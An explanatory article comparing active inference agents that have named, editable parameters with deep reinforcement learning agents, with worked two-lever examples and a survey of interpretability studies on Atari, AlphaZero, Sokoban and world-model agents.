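# Agents built on generative models with meaningful parameters, compared with deep reinforcement learning agents

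## What are the two kinds of agent, and what makes a parameter meaningful?

In artificial intelligence and the study of animal and human behaviour, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions, which change what it observes next. Examples include a driver in traffic, a chess program and a rat in a maze. Agents differ in how they use observations to choose actions.

A generative-model agent chooses its actions by inference and planning in an explicit probability model. The model describes how the hidden states of the world change and what observations they produce. It is called generative because running it forwards produces simulated observations. Many of the model's parameters are meaningful, which means they stand for something a person can name and check, such as the gap a driver likes to leave to the car ahead, or how much an animal trusts a lever that sometimes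 delivers food.

Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) trains neural networks by trial and error to choose actions that earn high cumulative reward. The networks store what they have learned in unlabelled weights. By 2018, deep RL agents had played Atari games at a superhuman level from raw pixels, mastered Go, and beaten top professionals at poker (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2018).

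Generative-model agents are appealing because a person can look at a parameter such as the preferred gap, understand why the simulated driver brakes when it does, and change the number if the braking is wrong. Deep RL is meant to spare people from having to write the model down. How far each approach delivers its benefit has to be tested empirically, and depends on the details of how the agents work.

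### Two levers and a hidden state

Suppose an agent faces two levers. One gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The agent does not know which is which, and can learn only by pulling a lever and observing the result.

The standard description of such a problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) defines it as a set of states, a set of observations, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action, and an emission function that gives the probability of each observation in each state. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees the observations but never the state itself. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the lever example, the hidden state is which lever is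 the good one, the actions are left and right, and the observation is a reward or no reward.

Textbook POMDPs also include a reward signal, but active inference, the neuroscience framework behind many of the generative-model agents in the literature, leaves it out. Active inference agents perceive and act by minimising quantities called free energies under a generative model, and they treat reward as an observation they prefer.

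A POMDP can describe both the environment and the agent's assumptions about it. The generative model is the POMDP that describes the agent's assumptions, and it can be wrong. For example, the good lever may give a reward six times in ten when the rate in the model is nine in ten. The model's parameters are usually grouped into blocks, each labelled with a letter.

| Parameter | What it stands for | In the two-lever agent |
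|---|---|---|
| A, observation | how probable each observation is in each state | reward with 0.9 from the good lever, 0.1 from the other |
| B, transition | how each action changes the state | nothing changes: the good lever stays good |
| C, preference | how much the agent wants each observation | c, the log-preference for reward over no reward |
| D, initial belief | what the agent assumes before it has seen anything | 0.8 that the left lever is the good one |
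| Temperature | how randomly the agent chooses between unequal options | 1 |

(Strictly, the state must also record which lever the agent has just pulled, so that A can assign the right chance of reward.)

The same blocks can be used for more complex tasks. In *An Active Inference Approach to Modeling Structure Learning*, a simulated agent sees one of eight animals, each a unique combination of visual features, and has to report which it is. When it is not certain enough to answer "hawk" or "minnow", it can answer "bird" or "fish" instead. In this model, A links animals to features, and C covers the outcomes of the reports.

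*Active inference with reusable state-dependent value profiles* divides these parameters into belief parameters and value parameters. The belief parameters, A, B and D, make up the agent's picture of the world. The value parameters are C, a prior E that favours some action sequences regardless of their outcomes (roughly, a habit), and a precision, which is the inverse of the temperature. Someone who wants to change an agent therefore has to decide whether to change what it believes or what it values. Designers can fix any of these parameters in advance or let the agent learn them. For example, *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) fixes A in one noisy grid world by assuming that the agent already knows how noisy its observations are.

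Active inference writes the preference parameter as a probability distribution over observations, which gives high probability to what the agent wants. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, connect this to ordinary reward by making the preferred probability of an outcome proportional to the exponential of its reward. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) point out in *Active inference* that adding the same constant to every log-preference changes nothing. With two possible observations, a single number c, the difference between their log-preferences, is therefore enough. At c = 2 the agent gives reward e², or about 7.4, times the weight of no reward, so the preferred probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. Because nothing in the environment makes one outcome the good one, *As One and Many* uses "outcome 1" and "outcome 2" instead of "win" and "loss"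 in a three-armed version of the task.

### Updating the belief

The agent's belief is its current probability distribution over hidden states. It starts at D, and the agent updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation. The agent multiplies the old probability of each state by the probability of the observation in that state, then rescales the results to add up to one.

Say the agent starts with a belief of 0.8 in the left lever, pulls it, and gets nothing. If left is the good lever, an unrewarded pull had probability 0.1; if right is the good one, it had probability 0.9. The new belief in left is

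0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31.

One pull without a reward is enough to change the agent's mind, because in its model the good lever fails only one time in ten. If the pull had produced a reward, the belief would have risen to 0.97.

With two states, the agent can calculate this exactly. With many states the calculation becomes too large, and active inference agents approximate it by minimising variational free energy, a score for a candidate belief. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2024) writes this score as complexity minus accuracy. Complexity is how far the candidate belief moves from the prior, and accuracy is how well it predicts what the agent saw. After the unrewarded pull, an agent that kept its belief at 0.8 would have zero complexity but would predict badly, and its free energy would be 1.86 nats (a nat is the unit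 of information that goes with natural logarithms). At 0.31 the free energy falls to 1.35, the lowest value any belief can reach, which equals the surprise of the observation, −ln 0.26. So minimising free energy gives the Bayesian answer when the agent can search over all beliefs, and an approximation otherwise.

### Scoring an action

Knowing the state is not yet acting. To choose, an active inference agent scores each plan by its expected free energy, G. Papers in this field call a sequence of actions a "policy", but in reinforcement learning a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, so "plan" is the safer word for a sequence. The most readable form of the score is

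G(plan) = −(expected information gain) − (expected log-preference of the observations).

Lower scores are better. The information gain is how much the agent expects its belief to change once it has seen the result. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) distinguishes information about hidden states (salience) from information about the model's own parameters (novelty). The log-preference term corresponds to expected utility in decision theory.

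Other papers use a form that looks quite different:

G(plan) = risk + ambiguity.

Risk is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between two probability distributions, from the observations the agent predicts to the ones it prefers. Ambiguity is the average uncertainty about the observation that would remain even if the agent knew the state. Champion and colleagues prove that the two forms are equal when risk is defined over observations. By Bayes' rule, information gain equals the total uncertainty about the coming observation minus the ambiguity. Substituting this into the first formula gives the ambiguity plus two other terms, minus the total uncertainty and minus the expected log-preference, which sum to the risk.

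A third version measures risk over states instead. Champion and colleagues show that it is only an upper bound on the others, rather than equal to them, and that it restricts what an agent may prefer. In their example, each of two states produces its usual observation with probability 0.6. Preferring a distribution of 0.8 and 0.2 over observations would then require preferences over states of 2 and −1, which are not valid probabilities. The same limit applies to the lever example. No state yields reward with probability above 0.9, so under the state-based version c could not exceed ln 9, about 2.2. Interpreting an agent's preferences therefore requires knowing which version it uses.

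Agents usually turn these scores into choices with a softmax, which makes the probability of each option proportional to exp(−G / temperature). Some agents instead take the plan with the lowest score. *An empirical evaluation of active inference in multi-armed bandits* (2021) uses this rule for agents that compete with bandit algorithms (methods for repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs), and notes that models of human behaviour usually sample from the probabilities, as the softmax does. The choice between sampling and taking the lowest score affects readability, as the discussion of levers will show.

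Researchers still disagree about whether agents should minimise expected free energy. Nuijten and colleagues show that an agent that plans by assuming it reached its goal and inferring its actions will favour plans that depend on luck. A proper planner therefore needs a correction for this as well as the information-seeking terms, and on three grid worlds their full objective outperformed versions missing either part. Planning can also require a lot of computation. Champion and colleagues note that the number of plans grows exponentially with the horizon, so two levers and ten pulls give 1,024 plans. A preference parameter affects behaviour only through a scoring rule and a planner, so two agents with the same c can behave differently if either of those differs.

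### The two-lever agent worked by hand

With a belief of 0.8 in the left lever, the chance of reward is

left: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74
right: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

The information gain is 0.25 nats for either lever, because a reward from the left is evidence for the same conclusion as a blank from the right. Since this term is equal for both options, it cancels in the softmax, leaving only the difference in expected log-preference, (0.74 − 0.26) × c = 0.48c. The probability of pulling left is therefore 1 / (1 + exp(−0.48c)), which is 0.72 for c = 2 and 0.87 for c = 4.

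Both forms of G give the same full scores. For c = 2, the left lever has an expected log-preference of −0.65 and an information gain of 0.25, so G = 0.40, while the right lever has G = 1.36. In the other form, the left lever has risk 0.07 and ambiguity 0.33, and the right lever has risk 1.03 and ambiguity 0.33. The gap between the levers is 0.96 in both forms, so both lead to the same choice.

After the unrewarded left pull the belief stands at 0.31. The chance of reward is now 0.35 on the left and 0.65 on the right, and with c = 2 the agent pulls left with probability 0.35. (That the last two figures for the left coincide is an accident of rounding and of c = 2.) For a general belief b in the left lever, the whole agent fits on one line:

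P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8 × c × (2b − 1))).

The table shows that c is not the agent's preference for the left lever, even though raising c raised the probability of choosing left.

| Initial belief in left | c | P(left) at first | P(left) after one unrewarded left pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| 0.80 | 3 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

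A higher c makes the agent keener on reward, so it more strongly favours whichever lever it believes is more likely to give one. After the failure, that is the right-hand lever, so the agent with c = 4 abandons the left more decisively than the agent with c = 2. In the bottom two rows, a keen agent with a moderate belief and a milder agent with a strong belief make the same first choice with the same probability, but after one unrewarded pull they favour opposite levers. This is much of what makes a parameter meaningful, because "wants it more" and "is surer of it" mean different things in ordinary language, and the corresponding parameters have different effects on behaviour once the situation changes.

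The choice rule matters too. An agent that always chose the option with the lowest score would pull left at first for every positive c, so no one watching it could tell whether c was 2 or 4.

Information gain affects an agent's choice when some actions yield more of it than others. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that tracks a position using a noisy sensor. When the sensor is equally noisy everywhere, every action yields the same information, so information gain doesn't affect the choice. When the noise grows with distance from the origin, staying put yields about 0.55 nats and moving two steps out yields about 0.17, so the agent has a reason to stay where its sensor is more accurate.

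The lever task can also include a lamp that shows for certain which lever is good but gives no reward. Looking at the lamp provides 0.50 nats of information, twice as much as pulling a lever. With c = 2, the agent still looks at the lamp only 17% of the time and pulls left 60% of the time. With c = 0.2, looking at the lamp becomes its most probable choice, at 37%; the switch happens at about c = 0.34. So c also sets the balance between exploring and collecting reward. *Active Inference with People* (2026) uses a similar parameter to run adaptive experiments, in which an algorithm decides which treatment to try next. This single factor scales the expected-utility term, and larger values shorten the exploratory phase.

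### What deep reinforcement learning does instead

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. It aims to maximise the expected return, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted by a factor between 0 and 1. François-Lavet and colleagues list three components, of which an agent may use one or more: a value function, which predicts the return from a state or from an action in a state; a direct representation of the policy; and a learned model of the environment together with a planner. Deep RL implements these components with neural networks.

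The simplest kind of network multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, adds an offset, passes the result through a nonlinear function, and repeats. Training adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For a value network trained by Q-learning, the error is the difference between the network's prediction for an action and a target, which is the reward the agent received plus the discounted value of the best next action as the network currently estimates it. Because the target depends on the network's own estimates, it changes as the network learns, which can make training unstable. The deep Q-network, which reached superhuman scores on Atari games, reduced this instability by computing targets with a copy of the network that was frozen for many steps at a time, and by training on random samples from a memory of past experience. Policy-gradient methods adjust the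 weights of a policy network directly, without going through values, so that actions that led to high return become more probable.

Some numbers in deep RL do have clear meanings, including the reward function, discount factor and learning rate, which the designer sets, and the output of a value network. A value network trained on many games with the two levers to predict the reward from the next pull only might output 0.74 for left and 0.26 for right, as in the worked example. But the 0.74 could reflect either a belief of 0.8 that the left lever pays nine times in ten or certainty that it pays 74 times in 100, and the output doesn't show which. Only the agent with the uncertain belief should switch levers after one pull without a payout.

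A generative model need not have meaningful parameters. In machine learning, the term covers any model that approximates the distribution of some data well enough to produce new examples, and a neural network can do that without a single labelled part. François-Lavet and colleagues give the example of generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples while another is trained to tell them from real data. The network that produces the samples is a generative model, yet its weights are as unlabelled as those of any classifier. A deep RL agent can also learn a neural world model, which predicts what will follow from an action, and plan with it. Whether people can recover anything from the inside of such a model has to be investigated case by case.

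The POMDP format doesn't guarantee readability either. A model with 1,000 states and four actions has four million transition probabilities. If a designer chose the states, a reader can at least interpret each number, for example as the chance of going from the kitchen to the hall when the agent turns left. But if a learning algorithm invented the states, the entry for state 412 to state 97 has no meaning beyond its place in the table.

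### Agents built to act and agent models fitted to behaviour

Researchers use generative-model agents for two purposes. An engineer builds one to perform a task, chooses c, and judges the agent by how much reward it collects. A psychologist or a traffic researcher starts with a person's recorded actions and looks for the parameter values that make those actions most probable.

The lever example shows how fitting works. Suppose a participant pulls left, gets nothing, and pulls left again. With belief 0.8 and c = 3, the probability of those two choices is 0.81 × 0.28, or 0.23. With belief 0.95 and c = 2, it is 0.81 × 0.64, or 0.52. The choices are therefore more probable for the confident participant than for the keen one. In real studies, researchers do this over hundreds of choices, and they encounter pairs of parameters that no data from the task could distinguish. Here, c and the temperature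 are such a pair, because only their ratio affects the probabilities.

*Introducing ActiveInference.jl* describes a library for the programming language Julia. A user builds a POMDP agent by supplying at least A and B, and can then use the same software either to simulate the agent's behaviour or to fit the agent to data. *A step-by-step tutorial on active inference and its application to empirical data* (Smith, Friston and Whyte, 2022) teaches the method to researchers who model cognition. *Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry* uses a two-step maze task to show how to specify the generative model that a subject might be using and then predict the subject's responses from it. *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making* tested human participants on a task related to the two-lever problem. They chose between a safe path with a constant reward and a risky path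 with varying rewards while researchers recorded their brain activity.

These fits are not always very informative. *Decomposing response inhibition* built a POMDP model of the stop-signal task, in which people must hold back a response they have begun to prepare, and fitted it to participants in a large study of American children. The fitted parameters correlated with the children's ADHD scores significantly but, in the paper's word, "subtly".

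The fair comparison also depends on the agent's purpose. An agent built to act is naturally compared with deep RL, because both are designed to do the task well. A model fitted to people is usually compared with a network trained to predict the same people. This may be a behaviour cloning network, which learns to copy recorded actions by supervised learning, without a reward, or a recurrent network, which carries a memory of earlier steps forward. Matching a cloning network at predicting drivers is a real achievement for a readable model, but it is little evidence of how well the model would drive compared with a deep RL agent.

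### Reading, predicting, editing

"Interpretable" has many meanings in machine learning. Here, an agent is interpretable to the extent that a person can read a part of it, use what they read to predict its behaviour, and change its behaviour by editing that part. A person may be able to do some of these things but not others. For example, they may understand a label that doesn't help them predict behaviour, or make an edit that works for reasons nobody can explain.

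The two-lever agent meets all the criteria, which is easy for such a small agent. From c = 2 and an initial belief of 0.8, a reader can work out with a pocket calculator that the agent will pull left with probability 0.72 at first and 0.35 after a blank. Raising c makes the agent pursue reward harder; going from 2 to 4 increases the initial probability of pulling left to 0.87. Raising the initial belief while leaving c unchanged makes the agent stick with the left lever through a bad result. Bringing the 0.9 and 0.1 in A closer together makes it slower to draw conclusions from any single pull. All of these edits take effect immediately, without retraining.

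In agents that learn, editing a parameter has side effects beyond what its label describes. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) compared four agents in a grid world that differed only in their preference distributions. Agents with intermediate goals as well as a final one performed best overall, but they learned less about how the grid world worked because they had less reason to explore. Someone who edited the preferences to make an agent faster would therefore also have reduced what it learned about its environment.

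A small policy network for the same levers could have four inputs for the last action and its result, sixteen recurrent units to remember earlier pulls, and two outputs for the probabilities of left and right. It would have 370 weights and offsets. Suppose training has given it exactly the behaviour of the two-lever agent, 0.72 at first and 0.35 after a blank. None of the 370 numbers is c or the initial belief. Someone who wants a keener agent can scale the outputs before the final softmax, which in this task happens to have the same effect as doubling c. But no single number makes the agent surer of the left lever at the start and still has it revise that belief by Bayes' rule. The usual remedy is to change the training task, retrain, and check whether the behaviour came out as intended. The network may well compute something close to the belief of 0.31 after a blank pull, but finding where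 it does so would take a separate investigation.

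## What can be read from a trained deep reinforcement learning agent?

Anyone with a copy of a deep RL agent's network can print all its weights and record its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while it plays. People who call such an agent a black box mean that they can't learn anything from these numbers. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual version of this claim, that deep networks without a symbolic interpretation are opaque and therefore hard to trust where safety matters. The review also treats model-free deep RL, in which the agent learns no explicit model of its environment, as a way of building reactive agents. A reactive agent responds to each stimulus with one action and keeps no model of the world.

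If a trained agent were only a set of reflexes, better tools for looking inside it would not help much, because there would be no plan or belief to find. Researchers have tested this. One popular tool did badly, which supports the black-box view, but other tools have since done much better on a small number of agents.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heat map laid over the agent's input, usually a frame of a video game. To make one, a researcher feeds the frame to the network and notes the score it gives each possible action. The researcher then blurs a small patch, feeds the altered frame in, and records how much the scores change. Repeating this for each patch produces a map that is bright where blurring changed the scores a lot. Other versions paint over a whole object with the background colour, or use the network's gradients to calculate how sensitive the scores are to each pixel.

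In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Deep RL agents became famous for opening a tunnel at one side of the wall, which lets the ball destroy the upper rows from behind. Saliency maps can highlight the tunnel, and the obvious interpretation is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested this reading by sliding the bricks sideways so that the tunnel appeared somewhere else. An agent with a general notion of a tunnel should produce a bright patch wherever the tunnel is. Instead, the patch weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore the pattern. The agent may have learned something about a tunnel in one particular place, but the claim that it had a general notion of a tunnel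 failed this test.

Their second test used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, where the saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. Perhaps the agent was using the score as a clock to look up its next move in a memorised route. The researchers reset the displayed score to zero at intervals, randomised it, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent's rewards fell by different amounts, usually because it died early, while the maps stayed much the same. Changes in saliency correlated only weakly with changes in reward, with coefficients between 0.04 and 0.27. The displayed score therefore affected how the agent played, but the maps didn't show how.

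The third test checked an impression from watching Amidar, that enemies become more salient as they approach the player. Over 1,000 frames, there was no substantial relationship between distance and saliency, and moving the enemies nearer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency.

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about deep RL agents that rested on saliency maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of what the agent had learned, and only three came with further experimental evidence. One claim was that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and it is hard to think of an observation that could disprove this.

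Saliency maps can mislead partly because blurring a patch creates a picture the game would never show, so the network's response to it may be a poor guide to normal play. A bright patch also shows which location matters but not why. The experiments covered two games and agents trained with one algorithm, so they don't show how often saliency maps mislead in general. They do support the paper's advice to use the maps to form hypotheses and then test them by changing the game.

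### Probing for concepts people already have

Another approach starts with a concept and looks for it inside the network. The small network for the two levers is a convenient example. To find out whether its sixteen recurrent units carry a belief about the good lever, a researcher could let it play a few thousand games and calculate the correct Bayesian belief b after every pull. The researcher would store each b beside the sixteen activations h at that moment, and then fit a linear probe,

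b ≈ w·h + w₀,

on part of the data. If the probe predicts b well on the rest, the units carry the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout, and the fitting adjusts only the seventeen numbers of the probe.

In the two-lever agent, the log-odds of pulling left are 0.8 × c × (2b − 1), which is a linear function of b. A probe would therefore recover the belief b perfectly even if the units encoded only the log-odds of the next action. To tell the two apart, the researcher would have to change the task, for instance by announcing a different payout before each pull. That should change the log-odds without changing the correct belief.

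The best-known use of probes on a game-playing agent is on AlphaZero, a deep RL system that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of the result, which a search procedure uses to look ahead. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) studied the network without the search. The concepts it probed for were functions that a computer can evaluate on any position. One of the simplest returns 1 if the side to move still has both its bishops and 0 otherwise. Others came from the scoring function of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, and cover features such as king safety and piece mobility.

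For each concept, they ran up to 100,000 positions from recorded human games through the network and trained a separate probe on the activations of each of its twenty blocks. A penalty on the size of the probe's weights kept most of them at zero. They scored the probes on 30,000 new positions, then repeated this for copies of the network saved at different points in training. They could then chart when the network acquired each concept and at what depth.

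A probe's high accuracy is weak evidence without a comparison, because the probe might compute the concept itself instead of reading it from the network. McGrath and colleagues therefore trained probes on the raw board and on an untrained network with random weights. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), which probed an AlphaZero agent for the board game Hex, used a stricter control. It scrambled the cells of every board in the same way, trained probes on the scrambled boards, and counted only the difference in accuracy between normal and scrambled boards as evidence that the network encoded the concept.

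Many human chess concepts passed the comparisons. For a typical concept, the scores stayed low until about 32,000 training steps. After that, they rose quickly over the first half of the network's layers and then levelled off. In all twelve of the extreme cases where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's overall score was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen in an exchange. Stockfish handles such exchanges in its search, but AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through one, so AlphaZero's network seems to have learned to look ahead a little itself.

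McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the network's evaluation of a position from only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After about 128,000 training steps, the fitted weights came close to the piece values that beginners learn. These meaningful parameters belong to the researchers' regression rather than to AlphaZero, so raising the weight for a rook would not make AlphaZero protect its rooks more.

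Those who consider these agents black boxes can point to several limits. The probes show correlation, and a network can carry information it never uses. When the researchers broke the activations down without using human concepts, most components in the later layers, nearest to the choice of move, remained unexplained. The network also matched Stockfish's measure of threats less closely as AlphaZero became stronger. Findings from one training run may not hold for another. In a standard opening where experts rate two replies as about equally good, two trained networks put around 90% of their probability on one reply, and two others put almost as much on the other.

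Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) investigated the unexplained part in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. From a given position, they took two lines of play from AlphaZero's search, the one it chose and one it rejected. They then looked for the sparsest direction v in activation space for which v·z, where z is the vector of activations, was at least as high at every step of the chosen line as at the matching step of the rejected one. Each such direction is a candidate for the concept that led AlphaZero to choose that line.

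A candidate concept was kept only if an earlier, weaker copy of AlphaZero could learn it, meaning that training on a few example positions improved the copy's performance on new examples of the same concept. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates, and a test for novelty relative to human games removed 27.1% of the remainder. People could learn the remaining concepts, at least in a small trial in which four grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying examples. But the concepts are hard to name. Schut and colleagues describe one as roughly a matter of manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies. A vector like this contains information about why AlphaZero plays as it does, but it isn't a meaningful parameter in the sense used here, because nobody can say what quantity it represents.

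### Plans inside an agent that plays Sokoban

The most complete account of a trained deep RL agent is of DRC, a model-free, recurrent agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the agent moves around an 8 × 8 grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. It cannot pull boxes, so a careless move can make the puzzle impossible to finish. DRC's memory has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square of the grid. The network updates this memory three times before each move.

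DRC solves more puzzles if it gets a few extra steps before it has to act. This suggests planning, though it could also be a side effect of clever reflexes. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tests both explanations in three stages.

They first guessed what a plan would have to contain. For every square, one concept records the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and another records the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either can also be "never". These labels depend on the agent's future moves, many of them far ahead, so predicting them takes more than information about the next action. The probes had only 160 parameters and were given the activations for a single square, but they predicted the labels far better than probes given only the board.

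The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Several paths grew at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes dropped a route that led nowhere. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps, the decoded plan became steadily more accurate over the fifteen extra updates this allowed.

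The last stage tested whether the plan controls the behaviour. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent would normally take the short one. While the agent played, they edited its memory by adding the probe's vector for "never" at the squares of the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made the same edits with random vectors of similar size.

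| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Same edit, random vectors | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same edit, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between sets, so the first-layer result for boxes is not strong. The other results are hard to explain unless the agent uses the arrows to decide where to go. Bush and colleagues also saved copies of the agent during its first 50 million training steps, and found that it began to benefit from extra thinking time as these representations formed.

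Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analyzed another trained copy of DRC and found that much of its plan could be read more simply, without any probe. (The two studies share an author, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, so they are not fully independent.) Going through all 96 channels by hand, they found 20 that map where a box will move in a given direction, 10 that do the same for the agent, and 29 that combine several directions. They call these 59 "path channels". Another eight show where the agent, the boxes or the targets are, and eight more hold the next action. They could identify no pattern in the remaining 21.

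They checked the labels by erasing what channels carried over from the previous step. Erasing this from the 59 path channels reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because there are more path channels, they also tested random sets of 37 of them, and the share still fell by 41.3%.

Taufeeque and colleagues next tried to change the agent's action by rewriting particular channels. This worked 99.7% of the time for one group of next-action channels and 86.3% of the time for the box channels. It worked only 53.2% of the time for the agent-movement channels, which matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Using a linear probe for the agent's movement worked 20.7% of the time. They attribute the gap to probes also putting weight on channels that only correlate with the plan. A probe can therefore predict well and still point to the wrong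 parts of the network.

Because the plan sits in identifiable channels, the researchers could also read the weights that connect them. When a square is active in the "push right" channel, one set of weights activates the next square to the right, which extends the path by one step. These weights amount to part of a transition model, the B of a generative-model agent, though nobody trained the network specifically to learn one. Walls produce negative values, and the same weights carry those values back along the path until it collapses and another can replace it. When two routes compete for a square, the channels suppress each other until only the stronger remains.

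This understanding allowed the researchers to edit the agent. It had trained only on 10 × 10 boards (the 8 × 8 grid plus its walls), and on much larger ones its long paths tended to fade before they were complete. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 enabled it to solve a 40 × 40 level, although the researchers also had to replace its final layers with a small probe because the originals accept only one board size. They had still found a parameter with a predictable effect that no one had designed into the agent.

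They also found that a number whose meaning is clear in training may have no counterpart in the trained agent. Long paths don't have lower values in the path channels, even though the training reward included a penalty of 0.1 for every step. The agent usually prefers short paths because they connect a box to a target first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. Someone who assumed from the reward function that the agent weighs path lengths would predict most of its choices correctly but misunderstand how it makes them.

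Deep reinforcement learning agents are therefore not always black boxes, and model-free ones are not always reactive. But DRC is unusually easy to study because its memory is laid out like the board, the rules of Sokoban are simple, and people already know what a Sokoban plan should look like. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment learns to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main mechanisms in four more DRC networks, all trained on Sokoban.

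### Policies that people can read directly

One can replace a trained network with a simpler model instead of interpreting it. VIPER, an algorithm that Osbert Bastani and colleagues introduced in 2018, turns the network into a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about the input that ends in an action. It runs the network, records which action it takes in each situation, and fits a tree to those records. It then runs the tree, whose mistakes lead to situations the network never reached. VIPER adds the actions the network would take in those situations to the records and fits a new tree. It gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would lose more reward, according to the network's value estimates.

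On a pole-balancing task and a version of Pong, the trees performed as well as the networks they copied. That version of Pong supplied the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as a short list of numbers, so the tree's branches could depend on readable conditions, such as whether the ball was moving left, rather than on the brightness of individual pixels, which would not be readable. Size also limits readability, since a person can follow one path through a tree with hundreds of branches but can hardly keep the whole tree in mind.

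*Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (Hein, Udluft and Runkler, 2017) presents a method for finding policies in the form of short equations. It is meant for industrial systems such as gas turbines, where trying out a bad policy is expensive and engineers want to understand a controller before they install it. The method first trains a neural network on recorded data to predict how the system responds to each action. It then creates up to 1,000 random equations and tests each one on this simulated system. It keeps the equations that earn the most reward, swaps parts between them, and repeats the testing and selection.

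To keep the equations short, the method scores their complexity by adding up points for each part. A variable, a constant, an addition or a multiplication adds 1 point, a division adds 2, a hyperbolic tangent adds 4, and an "if" adds 5. The policy tanh(3x + v), which sets a force from a position x and a speed v, has a complexity of 9. The search returns the best equation it found at each level of complexity, so an engineer can see how much added complexity increases the reward. Hein and colleagues ran the method on pole balancing, on driving an underpowered car up a hill, and on a simulated industrial plant. On these tasks, equations that the search evolved for reward did better than equations fitted to imitate a good neural policy.

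A readable policy still differs from a readable generative model because its rules mix the agent's beliefs with its preferences. For the two levers, a tree might contain the rule "if the last pull was left and gave nothing, pull right". A person can read this rule, use it to predict the agent's behaviour, and edit it. But if the levers began to pay out six times in ten, someone would have to work out a new rule, whereas the generative-model agent would need only a new value in A to derive its new behaviour.

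### Watching a world model's predictions

DreamerV3, from Danijar Hafner and colleagues, is a prominent deep RL agent with a neural world model. One part of the model compresses each frame into latent variables, and another predicts the next latent variables from the current ones and the chosen action. The agent learns its policy largely from sequences of these predicted variables. A decoder turns latent variables back into a picture.

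The decoder lets people see the model's predictions. A researcher can give the model a few real frames and a series of actions, then let it predict what follows without any more input. The decoded predictions form a video, which the researcher can compare with what happens in the game. If the video shows an open corridor where the game has a wall, anyone can see that the model is wrong. In this one respect, the model is easier to check than a large table of transition probabilities.

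The latent variables are as unlabelled as any other learned states. Nothing identifies the seventh variable as the one that tracks whether a door is locked, and there may be no such variable. The policy's input is the latent variables, not the video, so a small object that the decoder blurs away could still influence the agent's choices, and a detail that it draws sharply might have no influence. Finding out which details matter requires the same probes and interventions that researchers used on the Sokoban agent.

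### Labels before training and labels after it

Current research has not taken this kind of analysis much beyond small agents in games. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025), which studies large networks that control robots from images and instructions, notes that researchers have done relatively little to interpret networks for robotics. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) examines agents built on language models and observes that most successful explanations of how a network works internally come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. An agent's inputs, however, depend on what it has just done.

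Labour is a large part of the reason. To label the channels of one Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 by hand. They found the maps offset from the board by up to two squares and had to correct each one before it made sense. They then tested the labels by prediction, erasure and rewriting, and still had 21 channels without a label. Researchers would need a new list of concepts to look for in a network trained on a different game, and would have to repeat most of the work.

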